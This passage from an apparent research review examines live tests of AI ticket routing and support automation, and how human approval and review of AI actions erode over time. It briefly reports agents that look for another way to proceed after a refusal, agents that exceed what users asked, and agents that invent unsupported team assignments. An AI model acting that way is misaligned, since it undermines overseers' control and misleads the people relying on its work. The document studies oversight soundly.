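The averages also suggest that the system handled the easier cases. If each customer had one session and the automated 45% took no operator time, the other 55% took about 253 seconds each, 11% longer than the average when people handled everything. Either the remaining cases were harder, or picking up a half-finished session takes extra time. A company that plans its staffing from the 39% should expect each remaining case to be more demanding.

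### Why live acceptance differs from offline agreement

In offline tests, the model's output matched 65.5% of logged actions. In live use, operators accepted 92% of its chat transfers and 87% of its clicks, but only 51% of its messages. Several things could explain why the live figures for transfers and clicks are higher than the offline figure.

A support case often has more than one valid path. The offline test counts a valid alternative as an error, but a live operator may accept it.

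The live figures may also cover easier decisions, because they include only critical proposals, while the offline test includes every type of action. The transfer figure measures precision. It counts only the chats that the model proposed to transfer, so a system could score 92% and still miss half the chats that should have gone to another team.

Operators may also approve too readily, because accepting a proposal takes one click and rejecting it means doing the step by hand. T-Tech planted no errors, so its data cannot be used to measure how much of the 92% is due to leniency. Operators did, however, turn down about half of the messages.

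Many of those rejections had little to do with correctness. Borovkov and colleagues collected 9,370 rejections over four days, sorted them into seven groups and had annotators examine 100 from each. From these samples, they estimated that 37.2% of all rejections were acceptable proposals that operators declined out of preference or because they wanted to take an optional step first. Some operators only softened the wording or added an emoji. Another 43.2% were model errors, and 6.9% came from system limits, such as a customer's photograph that a text-only model could not process. The remaining 12.7% did not fit a stable category.

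The acceptance rate therefore understates the quality of the proposals because operators rejected some needlessly, but they may also have accepted some bad ones. In that case, correcting the rate only for needless rejections would make the AI look better than it is. Borovkov and colleagues examined why operators rejected proposals, but report no similar study of accepted ones. A team could avoid this problem by also having someone recheck a random sample of accepted proposals against the original chats.

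Noise in the verdicts also affects training. Borovkov and colleagues tried teaching the model to prefer operators' corrections to the proposals they had rejected. Its accuracy on ordinary actions fell from 76% to 70% with one method and 69% with another. They attribute the drop partly to the stylistic rejections and partly to an excess of difficult cases in the training pairs. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with options such as "acceptable with minor edits" and "missing verification". This would take operators slightly longer, but it would distinguish stylistic objections from wrong transfers.

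Logged human actions are also a flawed standard for judging an AI because operators have information the AI lacks. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe a later T-Tech agent that answers questions about a customer referral scheme. They checked 8,680 factual claims in operators' replies against the documents and records available to the agent, and could fully verify only 74.8%. About half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. An agent trained to copy such replies would learn to state facts it could not check.

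They also tested live whether an agent should be trained to resemble operators. They trained one version partly to match operators' reply templates, and another with more weight on supported facts and compliance with rules. The first version won 74% of the comparisons that were not ties when judged by resemblance to the templates, but it did worse in a nine-day randomised trial with about 3,800 customers per group. It closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, against 84.4% for the second version, and cut operator time by 11%, against 28.6%.

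### What "no significant difference" can hide

Borovkov and colleagues report no statistically significant change in service quality in any of the three original T-Tech tests. Three trained evaluators, working blind, scored each chat from 0 to 100 on the form that the company already used for its staff. They deducted points for faults such as wrong information, an incorrect transfer or a missing apology. Their agreement was good, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores are a much better measure of quality than the acceptance rate, because the evaluators had no stake in getting through the queue.

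The paper does not give the average scores or their confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell how large a decline the tests could have missed. A rough estimate is possible because T-Tech planned to sample 400 chats a day from each slice and assumed a standard deviation of 30 points. If each group supplied 400 chats a day for a week, the difference between the groups' averages would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If the AI turned one chat in a hundred from a perfect score into a zero, affecting 155 of 15,500 customers, the average would fall by one point and the test would probably not detect it.

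Bono's phishing experiment shows the same difficulty with missed threats. He estimated results for an agent with 80% precision and recall whose "not malicious" verdicts nobody reviewed. Analysts working this way found 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. Adjusting for experience narrowed the gap to four points, which was not statistically significant, and Bono concluded that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. But his p-value implies an interval from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better, so the experiment was too small to support that conclusion.

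An average can also combine a gain in one part of the queue with a loss in another. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised test that Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. The test involved 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. For the last 17 days of the month, 302 of the workers had an AI agent that handled standardised chats while they watched and could take over. They handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers had no agent.

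Across all chats, customer ratings did not change significantly. In the standardised chats, where the AI was working, they fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, and in the others they rose by 0.09. Standardised chats made up less than 6% of the total, so the small rise in the others outweighed the large fall. Wang and colleagues also describe the effect on repeat contacts as limited. In the standardised chats, repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.6 to 5.2. The rise was significant when they analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

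The gain in the other chats would not have shown up in T-Tech's tests, because T-Tech randomised customers and the same pool of operators served both groups. If supervising the AI freed operators' attention or tired them, customers in both groups would be affected. Alibaba randomised workers, and found that those with the agent switched away from their other chats less often.

Wang and colleagues then compared the AI's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start:

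| What happened | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem the AI could not solve | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | −0.01 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points, not significant at the 5% level | −0.52 |

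(The paper reads changes in the logarithm of chat length as percentages, for example 64.6% for the first row. The table converts them.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that people rescue a chat well when the AI reaches a technical limit, but poorly once the customer is angry. Workers who took over from the AI after a warning about frustration sent about 8.9 messages, compared with 10 after a technical warning. The explanation is plausible, but this part of the study is not randomised. The third row contains only chats where the customer became frustrated, and the researchers could not select human-handled chats in the same way, so some of the 0.93 points may reflect customers who would have been unhappy whoever handled the chat.

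A company can decide beforehand how much harm it would accept and then require evidence that the harm is smaller, rather than rely on "no significant difference". Stoianov and colleagues did this for the referral agent, setting a limit of 5% on critical errors. Blinded assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed segments, with an interval from 0.3% to 1.6%, which is well below the limit.

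The main test compared the agent with an older scripted bot for eight days, with over 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operator time per customer fell by 30%. Repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that the agent was not just closing conversations with people who still needed help. The share of dissatisfied ratings rose from 18.8% to 20.4%. This rise was not statistically significant, but fewer than one in ten conversations received a rating, and the data are also compatible with a rise of about four points.

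Average satisfaction was about 4.1 after launch, compared with 4.4 during the test. Stoianov and colleagues warn that the traffic may have changed. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether satisfaction fell because the traffic changed or because the agent was doing worse. A company could find out by keeping a few per cent of customers on the old arrangement for a month or two. The agent's low error rate is also weak evidence about systems that move tickets or change accounts, because this agent could only look things up and answer.

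### How a failing slice returns to approval

T-Tech's original system has a separate model and critic for each cluster of issues, so it can return one cluster to approval while the rest stay automated. A cluster with too few examples stays in the approval stage because its critic would be unreliable.

For each automated cluster, T-Tech monitors refused closures, corrections, repeat contacts, customer satisfaction and the estimated share of critical actions that operators would accept. If any of these crosses its limit, the software returns the cluster to approval. After retraining, the pair of models must get a new threshold and go through calibration, with a person checking every closure, before it may act alone.

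In the example queue, a new payment provider might lead the AI to misread checkout complaints. Payment tickets would then go back to approval, so the shop owner's ticket would wait a little longer for a person. Login tickets, such as those about forgotten passwords, would stay automatic.

Once the system closes sessions alone, operators no longer see the closures, so the company loses their refusals as a warning sign. Repeat contacts and satisfaction ratings remain, but they arrive late and many customers never give a rating. A team could still collect refusals by sending a random 5% of automated sessions through the final check. In a cluster with 200 such sessions a day, operators would check ten, enough to notice a sudden large drop in quality within a day or two but not a slow decline.

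T-Tech checks separately for changes in the interface. Every day, it counts the sessions that contain buttons or fields its software does not recognise, and sends an alert if there are too many. Other rules stop the AI when it enters a loop or departs from the expected procedure. These checks need no human verdicts, so they keep working at every stage.

### Other live tests of sorting and routing

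*COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) reports the closest randomised test of ticket triage itself, which predates today's language models. For each ticket, a system at the ride-hailing company Uber suggested the three most likely issue types, out of thousands, and three reply templates. Uber randomly assigned thousands of support workers to see the suggestions or not. Those who saw them handled tickets about 10% faster, and customer satisfaction stayed the same or rose slightly. This is good evidence that suggestions save time, but workers chose from a short list instead of approving one proposal, and the paper does not report whether they chose the wrong type more or less often.

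Alibaba tested suggestions on a similar scale. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in early 2024 that randomly gave some of 5,940 newer support workers an assistant that suggested text during their chats. As in Uber's arrangement, a person still handled every case.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a small test of when an assistant should pass a user to a person. With about 1,330 users in each group, a new version reduced the share of responses that offered to connect the user to a human from 9.6% to 2.5%. Responses that made the transfer at the user's request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. The overall rate of handoffs to people barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%, which the paper takes as evidence that the new version was not withholding help. That is reassuring, but the total could stay steady even if some users who should have reached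 a person did not. Offers fell far more than handoffs, so how often an assistant offers a transfer is a poor basis for judging it.

The bank Nubank has run live comparisons of five support agents, starting each new version on a small share of traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that satisfaction with the agent for card deliveries rose by 37 points and the share of customers served without a person rose by 29 points. The starting version could only search help pages and transfer the customer, so much of the gain came from letting the agent do more than that. Gupta and colleagues also note that a company can usually raise satisfaction with an AI by sending hard cases to people. The two figures are therefore best judged together.

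At Nubank, versions with better offline scores also did better live, which seems to conflict with T-Tech's experience. The results probably differ because the scores measured different things. Nubank's checks were for specific failures, such as not reissuing a card when the customer needed one, while T-Tech's misleading score measured how closely answers resembled those of operators. But Nubank discarded low-scoring versions before launch, so it is unknown how they would have done with customers.

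Evidence from other operational work is weaker. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports reviewed accuracy of 89.5% for a new support workflow and 79.0% for the old one, from two production samples of equal size. Both samples were scored on the same form, but the two workflows may have received different kinds of customers. In security, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared organisations that adopted Microsoft's AI assistant with others over the same period. Three months after adoption, incidents took 30% less time to resolve. Early adopters may also be improving in other ways, and Bono and colleagues say that such unmeasured differences prevent a causal conclusion. *Diviner* (2026), on an agent that diagnoses faults in large computer systems, similarly reports an "observed" fall of about 15% in the effort engineers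 spend before containing a fault.

None of these studies randomly assigned tickets to approval or automatic routing and then counted the missed urgent tickets. The sample size required may be one reason. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3% with 80% probability, a test needs about 760 urgent tickets in each group. The example queue receives ten urgent tickets a day, five for each group, so the test would take about five months. A week is enough to measure operator time, because every ticket provides data on it.

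## Case histories of deployed routing tools

The randomised tests in customer support mostly lasted days or weeks. Case histories follow a tool for longer and can show how a company came to accept it and what it took to keep it working. The most detailed one about routing is *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022), which covers a tool at the telecommunications company Ericsson. It draws on interviews with nine people involved, minutes of the tool team's meetings and routing records from April 2019 to February 2022. Three of its five authors work for Ericsson, and two of those built the tool.

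### From prototype to automatic routing at Ericsson

Ericsson's 4G and 5G systems consist of more than 20 modules, and the largest has over 1,000 engineers. Each morning, a few very experienced coordinators met to decide which module's engineers should investigate each new bug report. Hardly anyone else knew the products well enough to do this, and the coordinators had other urgent technical work, so they became a bottleneck.

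Research on Ericsson's routing tool began in 2011. Early prototypes combined several machine-learning models, which the researchers tested on about 50,000 past reports from two companies. When Ericsson began turning the prototype into a product in March 2017, it chose a single logistic regression, a simple statistical model, because it was easier to maintain and nearly as accurate. The model used the words in the report and fields such as severity and the submitter's country. The first developer was told the job would take two weeks, but the tool made its first automatic assignment two years later.

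From 2017, Ericsson's routing tool attached a note to every new report, listing the modules most likely to resolve it. The coordinators could read the note, so this was not shadow mode, but they still made every assignment themselves. After about a year, the tool was right roughly 50% of the time, compared with 75–78% for manual routing. A manager gave the team until November 2018 to reach 70%. The tool reached about 65%, and Ericsson put the project on hold. A later evaluation found an overall accuracy of about 66%, still too low for regular use.

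The tool's developers saved the project by scaling back their plan. At the end of 2018, they spent two days with staff from a module where the predictions were unusually good. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence, so they decided to automate only the confident predictions and leave the rest to the coordinators, with a note as before. Each module could have its own confidence threshold. Automatic assignment began in three modules on April 10, 2019. Three more joined that month, and the tool covered all the modules by the end of the year.

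Much of this depended on one project manager in the first module. He arranged for the people in his module to support the tool's developers, and told the developers that his people could cope with two or three bad assignments. He also knew whom to persuade elsewhere, and proposed which modules should come next. A controlled experiment would probably not show how much a rollout depends on such a person.

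### What the automatic assignments achieved

The tool assigned about 30% of reports by itself, and about 75% of those went straight to the module that eventually resolved them. Always choosing the most common module would have been right 14% of the time. Borg and colleagues give the accuracy for all predictions, confident or not, as around 50% in one place and 62.5% in another.

The 75% looks similar to the accuracy of manual routing, but the comparison probably favours the tool. Its confident predictions are likely to be for the clearer reports, which the coordinators might have routed more accurately than their average.

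Of all reports, including those that people routed, 81% changed hands at most twice and 7% changed hands at least five times. Some interviewees thought the tool had reduced reassignments, but the study has no figures from before the rollout to check this against.

Borg and colleagues estimate that automatic routing shortened handling time by 21%. They couldn't directly compare reports routed by the tool with reports routed by people, because a well-written report about an easy bug is both quicker to fix and easier for the model to route. With Ericsson's experts, they drew a graph of what affects handling time, such as a report's quality, difficulty and priority. In this graph, quality and difficulty affect who routes a report only through the model's certainty, so comparing reports on which the model was equally certain should remove their influence. They did this with a Bayesian regression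 that predicted the logarithm of handling time from the model's uncertainty and from whether a person or the tool had routed the report.

The method is reasonable, but it has two weaknesses here. The confidence threshold almost completely determined who routed a report, so reports with equal uncertainty usually got the same treatment. The regression can separate the two effects mainly because thresholds differed between modules and changed over time. The graph, as the researchers describe it, includes neither the module nor the date. If the modules with low thresholds also fixed bugs faster, their speed would appear in the regression as an effect of the tool.

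The tool probably still saves some time because it works at night. About half of the automatic assignments came more than eight hours before the coordinators' next meeting. One report from North America arrived between two and three in the morning, Central European Time. The tool assigned it at four, and a team in Asia picked it up within an hour. Under the manual process, it would probably have waited until about ten, after the team in Asia had gone home.

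### Why some teams resisted

Ericsson's modules form a stack, with applications at the top and radio hardware at the bottom. Bug reports used to start near the top by default, and the team at each layer added its analysis before passing them down. A manager of one high-level module estimated that the tool saved her team up to 50 hours a week, because they no longer received bugs that belonged to other modules. She was happy with a confidence threshold of about 50%, while teams on other modules wanted 98% or 99%.

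The tool worked much worse for a module at the bottom of the stack. That module began to receive reports it would eventually have to fix but could not yet investigate, because the layers above had not analysed them. The model had learned which module closed each past report, which is sometimes not the module that should start the work. The accuracy figure has the same flaw, because it counts a report sent to the bottom module too early as correctly assigned when that module finally closes it.

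Wrong assignments also took a lot of work to correct in this module. Its staff could often tell that a bug was not theirs without knowing whose it was, and finding out involved people from several other modules. Its maintenance leader thought that even 80% accuracy was "really not good enough yet". In the rule for when an AI should act alone, the cost of an error, *C*, was therefore much higher for this module than for those at the top, and most of the time saved was other people's. The project manager who championed the tool had found it hardest to introduce tools that took 15 minutes of one person's time to save another a full day.

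Clusters of errors especially damaged trust in the tool. When a new kind of problem appeared, the tool could send five similar reports to the same wrong place within a week. At one point, the radio module's team asked the developers to switch off automatic routing to it. Engineers also disliked having nobody to argue with, and one manager said, "You just cannot fight a machine."

Some of the resistance was not about accuracy. The bottom module's team once rejected a report because the coordinators hadn't sent it. The tool's developers replied with statistics on both methods and opposed exempting the module, fearing that others would ask for the same. At Softtech, by contrast, a tool has assigned every incoming issue since January 2018, and researchers there found no objections. Borg and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Ericsson's size and the complexity of its products.

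Even supporters wanted limits on what the tool could do. The project manager said that automating some fields, such as how critical a bug is, would be "complete suicide", because the highest rating means compulsory weekend work. Ericsson had automated routing but left people to decide urgency, much like the cautious team in the 500-ticket example.

By late 2021, the tool had become so unobtrusive that one of the three coordinators interviewed believed it only made recommendations, and another wasn't sure. This suggests the tool was introduced smoothly, but people can't review automatic decisions they don't know about. The coordinators also no longer saw every report, so they risked losing track of which customers were having trouble.

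### What has changed with language models

Ericsson's model could do little with a report whose useful details were in an attached log or image. Language models can read much more of this material, and they can also help find similar reports that have already been resolved. *CREST* (2025) describes work at Ericsson that finds such reports with a model trained on telecommunications text.

*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model system on ByteDance's cloud platform that decides which support tickets need urgent attention and from whom. The system rereads a ticket whenever the conversation continues, so it can still escalate one that first mentions an outage in the fifth message. It also checks whether staff already know about the fault. If forty shop owners reported the same payment failure, engineers would ideally get one alert instead of forty.

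The system's categories, such as system failure and customer complaint, are part of its written instructions, so the company can change them as teams' responsibilities change. A classifier like Ericsson's needs past examples before it can send anything to a new team. Newer systems can have this problem too. *TeleDoCTR* (2026) trains a language model on past telecommunications tickets to write the name of the responsible team, so a reorganisation would leave it with outdated examples.

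Some companies still prefer a small model for making the decision. *How AI Reduced Customer Bug Triage*, by Sethuraman, Ghose and colleagues, describes BugWiser, which classifies customer-reported bugs at the software company Salesforce. The team started with large language models but wanted consistent answers and usable confidence scores, so it trained a small model on engineers' past classifications. It uses a language model only to write summaries.

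### Three recent deployments

Two other companies have published figures from live use of their systems. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that drafts tickets for crashes in an Android app with tens of millions of daily users. *Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alerts in Adobe's online shop. In all three cases, employees of the company that built the system reported the results.

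| System | Stage | Main results | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android crashes (Alibaba researchers) | Summary approval: people review every draft | Right team first time in about 85% of cases; false tickets down from 30% to 8%; draft in about 8 minutes | Manual triage averaging about 4 hours; no earlier figure for routing accuracy |
| Adobe alerts | Agent diagnoses alone and can carry out some fixes; people confirm high-risk ones | Fault located correctly in 88.4% of cases; diagnosis in 2.3 minutes | Similar earlier alerts: engineers 82.4% and 18.4 minutes, support analysts 55.6% and 33.2 minutes |
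| Salesforce bugs | High-confidence labels can take effect automatically; people review the rest | About 90% of labels accepted unchanged; triage in less than a week | Over 300 person-days of manual work |

The crash pipeline handles about 800 groups of similar crashes a day. Ordinary software controls the steps and looks up which team owns the failing code, and a language model analyses the cause. If the software can't match a crash to a source file, it passes the case to a person. If it finds no code change that could have caused the crash, it does not produce a draft. Qiu and colleagues attribute the fall in false tickets to these two rules, not to a better model.

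An engineer accepted one example draft after 100 seconds. If that were typical, reviewing 800 drafts a day would take about 22 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs. The four-hour baseline cannot be working time if engineers handled the same volume, because 800 crashes a day at four hours each would occupy 400 people. Either it includes a lot of waiting, which is probable, or engineers used to triage far fewer crashes. The fall to eight minutes therefore measures how much sooner a draft is ready, but not how much labour the company saves.

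It is also unclear whether the 85% was measured on the pipeline's drafts or on the tickets after review. If it was measured after review, the reviewers let about 15% of tickets go to the wrong team. The monitor-detected incidents in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* reached the right team first time somewhat more often, but they are easier to route because a monitor can put the name of the failing service in the ticket's title.

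Adobe compared 250 alerts over 12 weeks with 250 similar alerts from before the agent was introduced. The gain in speed is far too large to be due to chance. The agent's six-point lead over engineers in accuracy is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 12 points. One alert about badly formatted content went off 72 times during the trial. If those are among the 250, the sample is much less varied than its size suggests. Because the system that stores the logs limits how often the agent can search them, the agent can also slow down when many alerts arrive at once, which is a serious weakness in a tool for handling outages.

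Salesforce's 90% is an acceptance rate, so, like T-Tech's, it may include wrong labels. If labels that take effect automatically also count as accepted, part of the figure reflects no human judgment. The time saving is hard to interpret because "person-days" measure work, while "less than a week" seems to measure elapsed time. For example, thirty people could do 300 person-days of work in two weeks.

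### Old team lists and missing owners

Any routing tool needs an accurate list of teams and their responsibilities, and companies keep changing both. Ericsson's engineers sometimes added new component names to the bug tracker before anyone had linked them to a module. The tool then made wrong predictions until someone monitoring it noticed. Ericsson now retrains the model every week instead of every quarter, and a team in Hungary has maintained it since 2017. A pilot of a few weeks can easily end before the need for this upkeep becomes clear.

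Labels for ticket topics also go out of date. *RAILS* (2026) describes a language-model system that groups real support tickets and creates new labels as needed, but never splits, renames or retires old ones. A company using it would have to clean up the labels regularly. In the example queue, if payments engineering split into a checkout team and a refunds team, the old label would remain and the AI might keep using it.

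A language model can also hide a gap in the list by inventing an answer. In the benchmark *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), language models built support agents from a company's documents. The testers deleted the rule for routing one kind of request, and the documents listed its owner as pending. An agent should then have left the team field alone or asked a person, but all seven builds contained a plausible but unsupported team, which led to 61 wrong routings. Some runs avoided the mistake only because they delayed routing until they had collected more information. A company could guard against this as the crash pipeline does, with ordinary software that sends a ticket to a person whenever the official list has no owner for it.

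Other relevant facts never reach the tool. *TriagerX* (2025) recommends developers for bugs in OpenJ9, an open-source software project. Developers there pointed out that the best-qualified person may be away or overloaded, so a technically sensible recommendation can look wrong in the records. The early evaluation, on 80 issues, also used a generous measure, counting the tool as successful if any of its three suggested developers took part in the issue, even just by commenting.

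### When staff saw the wrong scores

Companies rarely publish what happened when a live tool displayed wrong information, but there is a published account from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the tool predicted a high risk that a child would be removed from home, it also flagged the case as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. The county later discovered that a fault had made some of the scores wrong.

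*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They also found a need for services much more often when they investigated the underestimated cases.

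Staff took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that warranted the flag, up from 58%. But when a displayed score was wrong, they often relied on other information.

The most likely reason is that they had good information from outside the tool. They had the details of the call and could look up the family's records in a separate system where the data were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who approves tickets from an AI's summaries has no second source unless she opens the ticket, and if she was hired after the AI was introduced, she may never have done triage without it.

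The tool's design may have helped too. It showed a score with no explanation, so staff had no persuasive account of the case to accept. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have either exposed the fault or discouraged staff from checking the records. The county also treated the score as one consideration among several, so staff could decide differently without believing it was wrong.

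The fault may have been unusually easy to work around. It mostly replaced real information about a family with zeros, so the tool's scores left out histories that staff could still read. When a model misclassifies a ticket, there is no such obvious gap for staff to notice. Another difficulty is that the researchers calculated the "correct" scores later, when some records had changed. If an investigation added information that raised a family's score, the original decision to investigate would look better than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros. They also acknowledge that they can't tell from past records which feature of the hotline helped staff most.

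### Finding a fair comparison

In their study protocol, Borg, Jonsson and colleagues (2021) planned to compare Ericsson teams with and without automatic routing. They reported that nine of 19 teams had opted in, while the other ten received only recommendations. Teams that expected to benefit were the most likely to opt in, so any difference might have come from the teams themselves. The researchers could not switch the tool off for a random selection of teams, and the final study mainly compares modules at the top and bottom of the stack.

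Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret because companies rarely change only one thing at a time. Ericsson also introduced morning meetings at which each module looked through new reports, and Borg and colleagues warn that interviewees may not have separated the meetings' effects from the tool's. Successful projects are also more likely to get a published history. If Ericsson had abandoned its tool in 2018, there would probably be no study of how the modules came to accept it.

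A company can compare the AI fairly with human routers without withholding the tool from whole teams. It can randomly send a small share of the AI's high-confidence cases to people, without showing them the AI's choice. Suppose the AI in the 500-ticket queue has high confidence on 150 tickets a day, and the company holds back 15 of them. After 30 days, it can compare 450 tickets that people routed with 4,050 that the AI routed. If about a quarter of tickets need reassignment, as with Ericsson's automatic assignments, the difference between the two groups' reassignment rates would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Both groups contain only high-confidence cases, so the AI would not have the advantage of easier tickets.

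## Usage records and surveys: how approval changes over time

Case histories such as Ericsson's seldom follow individual reviewers closely enough to show whether they became less careful. Usage logs can, because they record every approval and refusal with its date, but they rarely include evidence of whether each decision was right.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

The most detailed published record comes from code review, in which a person reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews of pull requests that AI agents submitted to public GitHub projects over seven months of 2025. It covered the 400 people who had each given at least ten such reviews, 11,429 reviews in total. Reviewers could approve a pull request, request changes or only comment.

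| | First tenth of a reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Inline comments are remarks on particular lines of code, and their number fell by 22%.

The 14.5-point rise in approval probably overstates the change in a typical reviewer. The tenths pool everyone's reviews, so the 52 people who gave 50 or more reviews count for much more than those who gave ten. When Yu and colleagues split each person's record into an early and a late part and averaged over people, approval rose by 6.1 points. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for the rest.

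The percentages are also shares of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer used to comment twice on each pull request before approving it and now comments once, her approval rate rises from a third to a half, although she approved every pull request in both periods.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved approval. They may have had too much to review and eventually approved whatever was waiting. Or they may have habituated, reading less closely after many harmless changes.

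The researchers think habituation under a growing workload best explains the rise in approval, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment fewer per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before. If earned trust were the only cause, they argue, reviewers would approve more but inspect just as closely. But the number of comments depends on the problems in the code as well as the reviewer's effort, so someone who carefully reads every line of a good change has little to write.

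The evidence on workload is also indirect. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes waiting time, and nobody timed the reading. A growing backlog is plausible. In a later survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

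### The comparison with human-written code

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient overall, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. The approval rate for people's code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% by June. The rate for agents' code was 30.7% in January, but by June it was about ten points higher than the rate for people's code.

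This is good evidence against general leniency, but habituation to agents' code doesn't explain why approval of human code fell. Perhaps developers began giving agents the routine changes and kept the harder ones for themselves. That would raise the approval rate for agents' code and lower it for human code even if reviewers were as careful as ever. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, but this doesn't rule out such a shift, because size isn't a reliable measure of difficulty.

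Among people who had reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex (8.7 to 9.8 points), so improvement in a single agent is an unlikely cause. Improvement across agents could still be one, since the makers of all the main agents updated them during 2025. Approval was also more closely related to how many reviews a person had given than to the date. This fits habituation, but it also fits teams learning, as reviews accumulate, which tasks suit their agent and how to word its instructions.

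Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved, but they have no direct measure of code quality over time, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. New reviewers could provide that measure by grading a random sample of early and late pull requests without knowing the dates. If the later code was no better, earned trust would be a poor explanation, and if it was much better, the original reviewers may have been right to relax.

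### Approving commands and rejecting plans

People who use coding agents have to judge both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these two kinds of judgment separately, so little is known about whether careful code reviewers also read permission prompts carefully.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. An earlier, undated Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put approval of prompts at 93%. If both posts count the same thing, the rejection rate for prompts has more than halved, from 7% to 3%, but neither post defines its figure precisely enough to establish a trend.

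The gap in rejection rates between prompts and plans is much smaller per task than per decision. If a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each command, independently of the others, she has a 39% chance of rejecting at least one in 16, the same as the rejection rate for a plan. This weakens the case that the gap seems to make for asking people to approve one summarised plan instead of many single steps. Someone who makes one decision can still give it more thought than someone who makes a hundred.

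Most commands are also harmless steps in a task the user asked for, while a harmless plan can still differ from what the user wanted. T-Tech's support operators often declined acceptable proposals out of preference, and users may do the same with plans. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans contained a mistake.

Users also see more information when they approve a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative displays, whereas most permission prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line.

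Timing may also affect approval. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because the agent has not begun, but refusing a command interrupts a half-finished job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. A user who objects to the whole plan may therefore gain little by refusing one command.

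Anthropic's figures therefore make plan approval worth testing, but they do not show that it catches more errors. An experiment could test this by hiding the same error in a plan for some users and in a series of commands for others. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will keep to it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions.

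In a ticket queue, a batch is the equivalent of a plan. After a fault at a payment provider, the AI might propose closing 40 checkout tickets as duplicates of one incident. A reviewer who makes one decision for the whole batch has time to open several of the tickets, which she would be unlikely to do if she had to approve all 40 separately. But if the batch includes the shop owner's ticket, and the shop owner's checkout failed because of that morning's software update, approving the batch closes her ticket too. The reviewer would do better to open the tickets that least fit the shared explanation than the first few in the list.

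### How people stop reviewing

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission prompts switched off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some of these commands run without a prompt. Some of the rules cover anything written in Python or JavaScript, which in practice allows almost any action. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, so people must refuse less than 3% of all actions.

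Users who skip approval prompts may still be paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is close to what Billings called management by exception. This interpretation is reasonable, although some interruptions may only add an instruction, and a user who approves every step has less need to interrupt.

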